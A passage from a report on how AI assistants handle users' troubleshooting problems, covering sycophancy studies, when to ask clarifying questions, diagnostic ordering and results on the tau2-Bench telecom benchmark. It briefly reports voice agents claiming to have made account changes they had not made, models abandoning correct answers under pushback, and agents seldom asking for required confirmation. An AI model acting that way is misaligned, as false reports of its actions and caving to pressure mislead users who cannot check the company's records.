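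Real users, unlike Lee, don't object at random. Someone who writes that the menu isn't there has usually tried the instructions, and people object far more often when the instructions fail. Their objection is therefore evidence, even when it is as vague as Lee's, and a model trained to ignore bare objections would discard it.

Lee's models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The main recommendation is still sensible for models of any size. Tests of sycophancy should allow full replies and count the answers a model corrects as well as those it abandons.

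### Corrections that users miss

Even when a model weighs a user's claim correctly, the opening of its reply can mislead the user about its conclusion. In Lee's test of OLMo-2 7B with long replies, about 80% of the replies on one set of questions opened with a concession such as "You're right" or an apology, but the model abandoned only 20% of its right answers. A user who read only the first sentence would often wrongly think the model had changed its answer.

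In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers put false statements into requests for help, such as a student's request for search terms for an exam topic or a professor's request for papers on the topic. They gave these requests to seven models in five languages and had another model label each phrase that disputed or affirmed the false statement.

The models disputed the statement in 65.3% of replies. In 29.4% of all replies, they both affirmed and disputed it, usually affirming it first. Replies averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any disagreement. Much of the disagreement was indirect, such as calling a false claim "an oversimplification".

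In a study with 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, participants rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit correction reliably lowered the ratings. Even after one, they called the statement inaccurate in only 47% and 44% of cases, compared with about 29% after an indirect correction. Chinese speakers' ratings fell significantly only after replies that first affirmed the statement and then disputed it indirectly.

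The participants were paid survey workers, and the statements came from difficult academic subjects. Someone trying to fix their own phone has more reason to read closely. The study also disguised its purpose by asking people to pick out search terms, so some participants may not have been looking for corrections.

This study didn't test a complication that arises in technical help. When a user reports a missing menu item and blames the update, the right reply may be to agree with the observation and dispute the explanation. Saying "you're right" would appear to accept both. It would be clearer to say that the item is missing because the manufacturer never put it on this type of phone, not because the update removed it.

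### Do these results apply to the user's own system?

Most of these experiments use exam or general knowledge questions, where a model is right to trust a professor or a textbook over an ordinary user. But the user is the better source on what their own Settings menu contains, and a model that has learned to trust documents over users in general will get such questions wrong.

Some models seem to have learned to give documents more weight than users' claims. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models claims from users and documents about commonsense and arithmetic questions. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Training after the initial text prediction stage strengthened this preference, and in the Llama family it reversed an earlier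 preference for the user. The models are now old, and the preference was often slight. Li and colleagues didn't test whether it disappears when the user is describing something only they can see.

Research on sycophancy often leaves out users who have evidence the model lacks, sometimes for good reason. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's opinion, using questions chosen so that users are very unlikely to have new evidence. That makes any shift easier to attribute to sycophancy, but a low score doesn't show whether a model listens to users who do have evidence.

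*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 ways of stating a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Its categories for where a belief comes from are an authority, another person's belief, and hearsay. None of them covers direct observation, where a user reports what they have just seen.

Two other studies come closer to first-hand evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and then one more piece of information, introduced either as "something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the second wording moved the models' probability estimates 2 to 9 points less than the first. So models discount reported information somewhat, but nobody knows whether they do so by the right amount, because the dataset records only which way each piece of information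 should move the estimate.

Turkish has one past-tense suffix that usually indicates the speaker witnessed an event, and another that usually indicates they heard about it or inferred it. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) tested whether people and models use these suffixes to judge how far to trust a source. According to Jhang's summary, people showed a stable effect, while the effect in models was unstable and often went the wrong way. This suggests that models may not reliably give extra weight to a claim because the speaker saw it happen, though it is weak evidence about English sentences such as "I'm looking at the menu now".

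### Correct observations with wrong explanations

Two studies of agents do involve reports about a specific system. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with a benchmark of real software bugs. It split each bug report into an objective description, such as the error message and the steps to reproduce it, and the user's theory or suggested fix. It then kept the description and replaced the theory with a plausible but wrong one. The agents could check the theory by reading and running the code.

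| Model | Bugs fixed, original report | Bugs fixed, wrong theory | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% | −9.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% | −10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% | −10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% | −16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% | −20.5% |

All five models gave a wrong explanation too much weight, even when they also had a correct observation and could test both. The test is harsher than ordinary use because another model wrote the wrong explanations after seeing the correct fix, so they were always wrong and probably more misleading than most users' guesses. Some of the drop may also come from losing the original reporter's explanation, which could have helped.

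In FaulT-Bench, Tseng and colleagues gave three troubleshooting agents access to simulated networks, along with a ticket from a user. Some tickets described a real fault correctly, some blamed the wrong device or cause, and others reported a fault that didn't exist. Tickets that blamed the wrong device or cause made almost no difference to accuracy (+2.5 and −2.1 points). But the agents wrongly diagnosed a fault in up to 24% of the healthy networks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did so in 11%.

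So these agents could find the real fault despite a wrong explanation but had more trouble rejecting a false observation, while the agents in XYEval had trouble with wrong explanations. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. The simulated networks have 4 to 32 devices, so an agent can check most of them and find the real fault whatever cause the user suggests. A large program has many more places to look, so an agent can spend much of its effort on a wrong theory. But to conclude that a network is healthy, an agent has to stop looking, and these agents tended to keep going until they found something harmless to blame.

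In one of the tickets that report a nonexistent fault, users complain that their connection drops for a few seconds at random. The agent tests the connection and finds nothing wrong, which is correct because the researchers made sure the network was healthy. But a real intermittent fault would often pass the same test. Users who have watched the connection fail all day have better evidence than a few seconds of testing can provide, so an agent outside the benchmark would be wrong to dismiss their complaint after one clean result.

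Tseng and colleagues also rewrote the 72 tickets about nonexistent faults in different styles, and wording alone changed accuracy by up to 14.5 points. Accuracy depended much more on how much detail the agent could check, such as device names and addresses, than on how confident the user sounded. This agrees with the Bayesian example, where the screenshot counted for more than the bare report. Users who want a model to believe them will gain more from including details it can check than from adding emphasis.

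These agents could inspect the system, so neither study shows how a chat assistant responds when it has only the user's report. A direct test would use real devices whose menus differ from the published documentation. Users would tell the model either what they see or what they think caused the problem, and some reports would contain the errors described above. For comparison, the same models would also receive matching claims about products in general. If the models gave the user's word no more weight on the user's own screen than on products in general, they would be failing to use the user's one clear advantage as a source, which is being able to see that screen.

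## What should the model ask the user to check?

A user's ability to see their screen helps the model only if they look in the right place and report what they see. The model can ask them to do this, but each question takes some of their time and delays the answer they came for.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose someone asks a model for code that computes the area under a curve with NumPy, but doesn't say which version they have. NumPy 1.x has only `np.trapz`, while version 2.4 and later have only its replacement, `np.trapezoid`. Asking for the version adds one turn, but a wrong guess might add three, because the user has to report the failure, get a correction and try again.

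If the model is 60% sure of the version, guessing costs 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 turns on average, so it should ask. At 80%, guessing costs 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 turns, so it should answer and state which version it has assumed. Write p for the chance that the guess is right, L for the cost of a wrong guess and c for the cost of a question. Asking is better when:

(1 − p) × L > c

With these numbers, guessing and asking lose the same number of turns on average when the guess is 67% likely to be right. Stating the assumption also reduces the turns lost to a wrong guess, since a user who knows they have an older version can object before running anything. If a wrong guess then loses two turns, guessing loses an average of 0.8 turns even when it is only 60% likely to be right, so the model should answer instead of asking.

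This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) define it for AI agents as the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. The agent should ask only if that difference outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if no answer would change the advice, however unsure the model is. For example, the fix for `np.float_` works in both old and new versions of NumPy, so knowing which version the user has would not change the advice.

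The required confidence also depends on the stakes. If a wrong guess would delete settings that take 30 turns to restore, the model should ask unless it is about 97% sure. A fixed threshold can't suit both that case and the one with the curve. Dong and colleagues compared their method with fixed thresholds in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of the tasks involved a fault in the user's own system.

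The calculation so far assumes that the user answers correctly. If users name the wrong version 10% of the time, asking takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 turns, which is more than a guess that is right 60% of the time. A question that people often answer wrongly may not be worth asking until the model words it better.

The model can also avoid the choice by giving an answer for each version. Suppose reading a second set of instructions and picking the right one takes the user the equivalent of 0.3 turns.

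| Option | Cost in turns if 60% sure | Cost in turns if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Ask | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer for both versions | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On these numbers the branched answer is clearly better, and models should probably use it more. But it gets worse as the number of versions grows. With six versions and 0.3 turns for each extra branch, it takes 1.5 turns, more than asking a question. It also needs to start by telling the user how to find out which branch applies. And the model has to know every version it describes, which is doubtful given how often the models in LibEvoBench attached one version's arguments to another. In code, the program can sometimes choose the branch itself. For example, a line that uses `np.trapezoid` if it exists and `np.trapz` otherwise takes the user almost no effort.

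Users can also correct a wrong answer without being asked anything. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates the value of both these corrections and its own questions. When simulated users could correct its answers, the agent often estimated that asking first had no advantage, and it needed fewer exchanges overall. For software help, this suggests guessing when a wrong step is harmless and fails visibly, such as opening a menu. The model should ask before suggesting a command that deletes files, because a correction would come too late.

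### Which check should come first?

Often there are several possible causes, each with its own remedy. Imagine that a notes app has stopped syncing and the model can suggest three steps, with these made-up chances and times:

| Step | Chance that it is the fix | Minutes | Chance per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the app and sign in again | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Restart the phone | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
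| Turn the sync setting back on | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

Starting with the most likely fix takes the user an average of 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 11.2 minutes. The user always spends 10 minutes reinstalling, and has a 50% chance of needing the 2-minute restart and a 20% chance of needing the 1-minute setting change.

*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1995) showed that when there is a single fault, it is best to try the steps in order of their chance of success per unit of time or money, highest first. Here that means the setting, then the restart, then the reinstallation. This order takes 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.6 minutes on average.

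This works because swapping two neighbouring steps saves time on average whenever the later one has the higher chance per minute. For example, restarting before reinstalling wastes 2 minutes in the 50% of cases where reinstalling is the fix, an average of 1 minute, but saves 10 minutes in the 30% of cases where restarting is the fix, an average of 3. Repeating such swaps puts the steps in order from the highest chance per minute to the lowest.

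The rule needs several assumptions, and real faults often break them:

- There is exactly one fault. If the sync setting is off and the app is also damaged, turning the setting on won't bring syncing back, and the model may wrongly rule the setting out.
- The user can tell straight away whether a step worked. With a fault that comes and goes, a restart may seem to have fixed it.
- The cost of a step doesn't depend on the order. In practice, someone who already has the Settings page open can check a second item there in seconds.
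- The costs include everything that matters. Reinstalling a notes app that hasn't synced may delete the notes, which is a much bigger cost than 10 minutes.

A step can also change what earlier observations mean. A follow-up paper, *Decision Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1996), gives the example of a computer that can't print over the network but can print once someone sets it to print locally. To combine the two results, a troubleshooting system has to represent which parts of the computer stayed the same between them. A chat model has the same problem when the user has changed settings since sending a screenshot.

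The simple rule also ranks only steps that might fix the fault, so it leaves out checks that only identify the cause. Suppose a status page in the notes app shows which of the three causes is responsible, and opening it takes a minute. The user can then go straight to the right fix, and the average time is 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.8 minutes, which is less than the best order takes without the check. Checking the page first saves time on average as long as it takes less than 1.8 minutes.

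In a chat, each message adds a delay, so it makes sense to ask for the two quick steps in one message and leave the reinstallation for later. Companies sometimes set the procedure in advance. For example, agents in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a simulated help desk, follow a phone-support manual.

### How to word the request

Software developers have relied on other people's descriptions of faults for decades. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008) surveyed Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla developers and people who reported bugs to those projects. They asked developers which three items of information had helped most, and reporters which three were hardest to provide. Each percentage below is a share of the respondents who had used or provided that item.

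| Item | Developers: among the most helpful | Reporters: among the hardest to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that reproduce the fault | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (such as a Python traceback) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case | 51% | 75% |
| Screenshot | 26% | 8% |
| Version number | 12% | 1% |

Stack traces stand out because they are helpful and fairly easy to provide. Bettenburg and colleagues add that the traces rarely contain errors because people copy and paste them. Developers complained much more about mistakes in the steps to reproduce a fault, which reporters write in their own words. For the same reason, the model should ask for the exact error text. "Please paste everything from the first line of the error to the last" is a better request than "What was the error?", which users may answer with a summary.

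Version numbers score low, and *The significance of bug report elements*, based on interviews with 35 developers and a survey of 305, also ranks them below crash descriptions and stack traces. But a developer usually repairs the program for everyone, and one Mozilla developer commented that most of the project's bugs occur on all platforms. The version matters more when a model is helping one person, because the instructions have to match that person's copy. The version number is also the easiest item in the table to supply.

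Easy to supply doesn't mean always right. Eclipse users filed 205 bugs under Windows that developers later moved to Linux. A model can reduce such errors by asking for a command's output instead of the user's recollection. For NumPy, the user could run this in the window where the program failed:

`python -c "import numpy; print(numpy.__version__, numpy.__file__)"`

It prints the version and the folder NumPy loaded from, so the user's reply also helps show whether they checked the right environment.

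A screenshot takes little effort and can show things the user wouldn't have thought to mention, but people rarely send one unprompted. *Helping the Helper* (Sharifi, Shomee et al., 2026) collected 57 requests for help with phones and tablets from 27 people aged 60 or over. Participants had received tutorials on recording their screens, but only nine requests came with a screenshot and none with a recording. The researchers classed 24 of the requests as incomplete, including one about something that had "blown up so huge I can't move it". A model should therefore ask for a screenshot and explain how to take one. It should also tell the user to cover passwords and other private details, which full screenshots and logs often contain.

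Not every unclear request needs a question, though. When Sharifi and colleagues had a language model clarify and rephrase the requests, the accuracy of automated solutions rose from 35% to 69%, apparently because some of the difficulty was in the wording.

When the user has to describe a menu in words, "What do you see under Settings?" is usually better than "Do you see Privacy?", because after a "no" to the second question the model has to guess again. Suppose a setting is equally likely to be under any of eight headings, and the model would recognise the right one if it saw the list. Asking about the headings one at a time takes 4.4 questions on average, while asking for the list takes one. An open question also doesn't suggest an answer that a user eager to cooperate might just agree with.

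An open question should still specify where to look. "Can you tell me more?" leaves the user to work out what the model needs. A model that can see the screen should read it rather than ask the user to. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, criticises agents for asking users to choose without listing the options, such as the colours in stock, when those options were on the screen. A chat model that lists menu options from memory, by contrast, may include some that don't exist.

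Apps can collect much of this without asking the user. *FeedAIde* (2026) describes a feedback tool for iPhone apps that gives the model a screenshot, the app version, the device model and the user's recent actions. The model can then ask about what only the user knows, such as what they were trying to do.

### Do models ask enough?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports how often assistants and users asked for clarification in logs from two services that run on OpenAI models. The assistants asked in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. The rate was also 2% in a comparison set of conversations where a person played the assistant, so the assistants' low rate isn't necessarily a failure to ask.

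How users responded is better evidence. Users of the AI services rephrased a request or corrected a misunderstanding in up to 23% of their turns, compared with at most 7% when the assistant was a person. The tasks differed, so models' tendency not to ask questions may explain only part of the gap. These problems also tended to continue. In one set of logs, users corrected or rephrased something in 12% of first turns, but in 30% of turns that came right after a correction or rephrasing.

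Shaikh and colleagues also built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real prompts. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice, because they nearly always answered immediately. The score probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers decided which prompts needed a clarifying question using a second model's predictions of what users would do next, and those predictions were only modestly better than chance. For example, the benchmark labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but most people would probably rather get an answer.

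Newer models still rarely ask users questions, at least when they work as agents. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 computer tasks. Simulated users reworded the tasks, often leaving out requirements, and the models could ask them up to five questions per task. The models asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, a fifth of which used the original, complete instructions. On average, they met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the reworded ones.

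Asking more often wouldn't be enough to close that gap. Only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, and requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss. In most of the runs that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user mentioned and got it wrong.

*CONTRA* (2026) describes a similar split in coding agents. Agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that generates questions from disagreements between draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. More reasoning doesn't seem to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

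### Training a model to ask

Reinforcement learning that rewards only a finished task gives a model little information about which of its questions helped. A model that asks the right question and then makes a coding mistake gets no credit for asking. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for each turn based on how much the reply changes what the model does next.

Suppose a model asks for the NumPy version, the user replies "2.4", and the model writes `np.trapezoid`. The training procedure measures how probable that next step was, then measures it again with the user's reply replaced by "No information found." The reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, averaged over the tokens. If `np.trapezoid` were a single token with a probability of 0.9 after the reply and 0.3 without it, the reward would be ln(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. If the reply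 made no difference, the reward would be zero. This is close to the value of information, but it measures whether the reply changed the action, not whether the change was an improvement. The reward would be the same if the user had given the wrong version number. Kong and colleagues therefore combine it with a reward for completing the task, and performance fell sharply when they removed the task reward.

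They trained two small Qwen models with simulated users. On a programming test where the model has to discuss the requirements first, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from solving 14.0% of the tasks to 42.6%, slightly above GPT-4.1. The best of the other training methods reached 35.2%. On telecom support, the task closest to this report's subject, the same model improved only from 14.4% to 18.1%. During training on the shorter tasks, the useful questions moved to the start of the conversation, and the highest-reward turns were far more often specific questions than generic ones (58.8% against 12.4%).

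In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested a trained model on real people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and rewarded a small Qwen model for recovering them by asking a simulated user. With one question allowed per hidden detail, the model recovered 78% of them, compared with 28% before training. When it could not ask questions, training made no significant difference, so the model had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better.

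In the study that followed, 76 people tried to recreate a photograph that they could see and the model could not. This is close to a user describing their own screen, though the goal was to match a picture rather than fix a problem. The trained model produced better matches, and its questions were longer and less often answerable with yes or no.

In simulations where the model could decide whether to ask another question, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details than when it had to ask all the questions it was allowed.

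### Don't questions annoy people?

An assistant that answers a simple request with a list of questions is irritating, and someone with a broken phone may want to be told what to press. Developers take this seriously, and Anthropic instructs its models to act before asking. The calculation above should therefore include annoyance. If a question counts as two turns instead of one, the model should ask only when it is less than 33% sure of its guess. This justifies asking less often, but not guessing when the model has no idea or when the wrong step could destroy something.

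Bad questions and wrong answers also waste people's time. In the photograph study, participants could stop answering whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.90 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained model. They read and wrote more per question with the trained model, and about 72 more words per picture in total. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people keep answering while they feel something important is missing, and stop once they have conveyed it.

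The study didn't measure annoyance, and the participants were paid, with a bonus for good results. Someone whose phone has just failed may be much less patient. The model could suggest the safe step most likely to help and ask for the one missing fact in the same message, so the user has something to try while looking for that fact.

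## How well do models guide a user through a repair?

A repair often takes several rounds of checks and fixes, and the user has to do at least some of them. If a customer's phone has no service, a phone company's AI support agent can lift a suspension on the line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. In this setup, called dual control, the user and the AI agent can each observe and change parts of one system.

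Most of the evidence on how well models guide users through repairs comes from the benchmark *τ²-Bench*. Researchers at the customer-service AI company Sierra and the University of Toronto released it in June 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, simulated airline and retail customers could only talk. *τ²-Bench* added telecom customers who can also operate a phone.

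### Two parties and one phone

The telecom agent has a support manual, seven tools that look things up in the company's records, and six that change those records. A second language model plays the customer, who can't see the records. The customer has 15 tools that read the phone's state and 15 that change it, and the agent can't use any of them.

The researchers model this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. "Decentralised" means each party chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" means neither sees the whole system. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current state and the latest action. The state consists of the company's records, the phone's settings and the conversation so far.

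On each turn, one party either uses a tool or sends a message. Only the party that used a tool sees its output, so the agent learns what is on the phone only if the customer reports it. But an action by one side can affect the other. For example, when the agent enables roaming on the company's side, the phone can then connect abroad. Both parties share one reward, which in telecom depends on whether the phone works at the end.

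### One repair from start to finish

In one task, a customer's phone shows "No Service" because the researchers have turned on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card.

The agent asks the customer to identify himself and finds his account, which is active. It then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he can see any signal bars. The customer runs a status check, which shows that airplane mode is on, there is no signal and the SIM card is invalid. He reports the first two, which the agent asked about, but not the invalid SIM card.

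The agent asks the customer to turn airplane mode off. He does, and reports that there is still no signal. The agent then asks him to check the SIM card, whereas an agent that assumed a single fault might have wrongly ruled out airplane mode as a cause. The phone shows the card as "invalid or not recognized". In the manual, the fix for a card that shows as "Missing" is to reinsert it, and the agent sensibly recommends the same here. The customer reinserts the card, sees a full signal and says goodbye.

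The repair took 14 messages. When the researchers also gave the agent the phone's tools, it used the same four tools in the same order without sending any messages. Its first check showed the SIM warning, which the agent in the conversation didn't learn about until two requests later.

### The first results

The researchers built the tasks from small faults, each with code that creates it, steps that fix it and a test that checks whether it is gone. They combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, then chose 114 with a balanced mix of problems and difficulty levels. A program confirmed that each task had a solution and that the phone stayed broken until every fix was in place.

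Of the 114 tasks, 29 concern a phone with no service, 36 concern mobile data and 49 concern picture messages. Picture messages need mobile data, which needs service, so a problem with any of the three can make a picture message fail. Picture message repairs take six actions on average and up to 12, compared with an average of 2.3 for a phone with no service.

On their first try, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 had solved 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Success rates fell towards zero for repairs that needed more than seven actions. Some decline is unavoidable, since an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete an eight-step repair without a mistake only 43% of the time.

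To find out why the agents failed, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in two further conditions:

| Condition | Who operates the phone | What the agent gets besides the manual | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Customer | Nothing | Diagnosis and guidance together |
| No user | Agent | A ticket describing the problem and what counts as fixed | Diagnosis and tool use alone |
| Given plan | Customer | The exact steps for both parties | Guidance, with the diagnosis already done |

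Working through a customer lowered GPT-4.1's score by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Their scores without a customer were therefore about 52% and 67%, so diagnosis was also a serious problem. Both models did better when given a plan, and o4-mini improved more than GPT-4.1.

The drops of 18 and 25 points reflect both how badly the agents explained things and how much less information they had when working with a customer. Without a customer, the agent has the ticket and sees every tool's full output, including details like the SIM warning that a customer may not mention. The drop was also much smaller for long repairs (under 20 points) than for short ones (30 to 40), because the agents often failed the long ones even with full control.

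A more detailed manual, with a workflow for each type of problem, slightly improved scores both with and without a customer, but lowered them when the agent already had the plan. The researchers suggest that the extra instructions confused the models.

Some customers also had a persona. The "easy" one is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and comfortable with everyday phone functions. The "hard" one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, shares information only when asked and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. As expected, agents did better with the administrator.

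When the customer had no persona, though, the models did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. This is unexpected, since a customer with no particular traits would seem to fall between the librarian and the administrator. One possible reason is that the administrator is described as giving detailed feedback on every instruction, which would help an agent whatever the customer's technical skill. Chance may also play a part, because each task had only one persona, so the three groups contained different tasks.

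### Scores in 2026

The 2025 scores are now largely outdated. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 98.0% of the telecom tasks, with GPT-4.1 still playing the customer.

| Model | Telecom tasks solved on the first try |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% |
| o4-mini | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0% |

The penalty for working through this simulated customer has almost disappeared for the strongest models, which score 98% and so could gain at most two points without the customer.

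Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, shows two models at 99.1%, which amounts to failing one task in 114, and a third at 98.8%. The top three include small models such as GLM-4.7-Flash, so the test no longer separates the best models from much cheaper ones. The tasks and the code that generates them have been public since 2025, and some developers may have trained their models on similar tasks.

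Changes to the instructions can make scores hard to compare. OpenAI left other companies' results out of its table because those companies had adjusted the prompts. Kong and colleagues rewrote the simulated customer's instructions after studying its failures. In their version, the customer must check the phone before answering any question about its status, and must not stop when a speed test shows "good" if the goal was "excellent". Both corrections are sensible, but they also make the customer more reliable at helping the agent.

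Newer tests in the same family are harder, partly for reasons that have little to do with guiding a user. In Sierra's banking tasks, for example, the agent has to find the right procedure in a large collection of documents. Sierra reports that the best first-try score on these tasks is about 63 points short of perfect.

### Repairs by phone call

Many people with a broken phone or router would rather call than type. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tasks to three models that process speech directly. In telecom, the models solved 20% to 58% of the tasks with clean audio, and 18% to 40% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

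The researchers examined 91 failed calls from across the benchmark. Agents often misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out, and then couldn't find the account. Some agents also claimed to have made a change when they hadn't. This is a problem under dual control because the caller can check the phone but not the company's records.

According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best voice agent score across telecom, retail and airline tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text models. The latest increase, of 29 points, came from an xAI model that reasons during the call. This suggests that weaker reasoning caused much of the gap with text models, and mishearing only part of it.

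*MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers kept a text model as the agent, transcribed the caller's speech for it and converted its replies to speech. In telecom, the success rate by voice was 86% to 104% of the rate by text, depending on the condition and on which model judged the calls. In retail it was 67% to 80%, which the researchers attribute largely to misheard names and email addresses during identity checks. The comparison with Ray and colleagues is rough because the studies scored success differently. Sierra had not yet published a direct comparison of the two designs.

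### Does it help to know who the user is?

*τ²-Bench* acknowledges that its test doesn't explicitly model the gap between expert and novice. A good support worker notices what a caller understands and adapts the explanation. Purwar and Choudhary tried to test this kind of adaptation by varying what the agent knew about the customer. The agent received either no description, a fixed persona, or a description that a model inferred from the last 16 messages and updated during the conversation.

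The fixed persona made things worse for inexperienced telecom customers, by text and by voice. Purwar and Choudhary suggest that the help such a customer needs changes during the call, while the persona stays the same. Even the updated persona didn't raise the overall telecom score, which combines success with measures such as efficiency and error recovery. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the score was 0.44 with no persona, 0.40 with the fixed one and 0.42 with the updated one. The order was the same with GPT-5 as the judge.

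These figures depend on the reliability of the judges, which often disagreed. Pass rates for telecom calls were up to 17 points higher when GPT-5 was the judge than when GPT-4.1 was. In one retail condition, GPT-4.1 rated 97% of the agent's clarifying questions as necessary, while GPT-5 rated only 25% as necessary. The correct response to a locked SIM card was to transfer the customer to a human, but the judges counted some of these transfers as successes and others as failures. *τ²-Bench* avoids this problem in telecom by using code to check the phone's final state.

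Both judges did agree that when an action required the customer's confirmation, telecom agents asked for it only 16% to 27% of the time.

### What the simulated customer makes easy

The *τ²-Bench* researchers had people check conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer:

| Tasks | Conversations checked | Any error | Error serious enough to prevent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
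| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

In all eight telecom errors, the customer ended the conversation before the agent could transfer them to a human. Retail and airline customers also forgot requirements and invented details. The researchers credit the improvement to the phone's tools, which let the customer look up the phone's state instead of remembering or making up an answer.

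The serious errors could account for up to six of the points the 2025 models lost by working through the customer. GPT-5.5 failed only 2% of the tasks, so these errors must be rarer in its conversations. Either someone has fixed the problem or a better agent gives the customer fewer chances to leave early.

The simulated customer follows its script reliably but doesn't behave like a real one. It gets a clear text result from each check and is instructed never to make one up. It never looks at the wrong phone or overlooks an item halfway down a page. It uses a tool only when the agent asks. If the agent requests several actions at once, the customer asks the agent for one at a time, so the benchmark can't reward an agent for combining two quick checks in one message.

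The agent's job is easier too, because its manual lists nearly everything the customer can do on the phone. The agent only has to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, and the customer uses the matching tool. On a real phone, the user or the model has to know where the switch is, and a model working from memory may send the user to a menu that has moved or never existed. *τ²-Bench* hardly tests this problem, so a score of 98% shows that a model can choose the right checks and fixes from an accurate manual, but not that it can find the setting on an unfamiliar phone.

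### Trials with real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the normally simulated customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from the original τ-bench, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The simulated customers were politer and gave more information at once. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and wrote a short message in 1%, compared with 15% and 29% for people. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

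Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator more realistic by giving GPT-5-mini a persona based on these findings. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The 14-point difference in success is only a rough measure of how much simulated users inflate an agent's success rate. The participants were paid to act out someone else's problem, and an agent can fail because a participant forgets a detail in the instructions. The scoring was also questionable. Participants considered 71% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Still, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another study based on τ-bench, calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" for people.

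*SWE-Together* (2026), a study of coding sessions, suggests otherwise. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So a simulator can convince people who read the sessions. But this doesn't show that an agent would succeed equally often with real and simulated users, since a simulated customer who always reads the screen correctly may look normal in a transcript.

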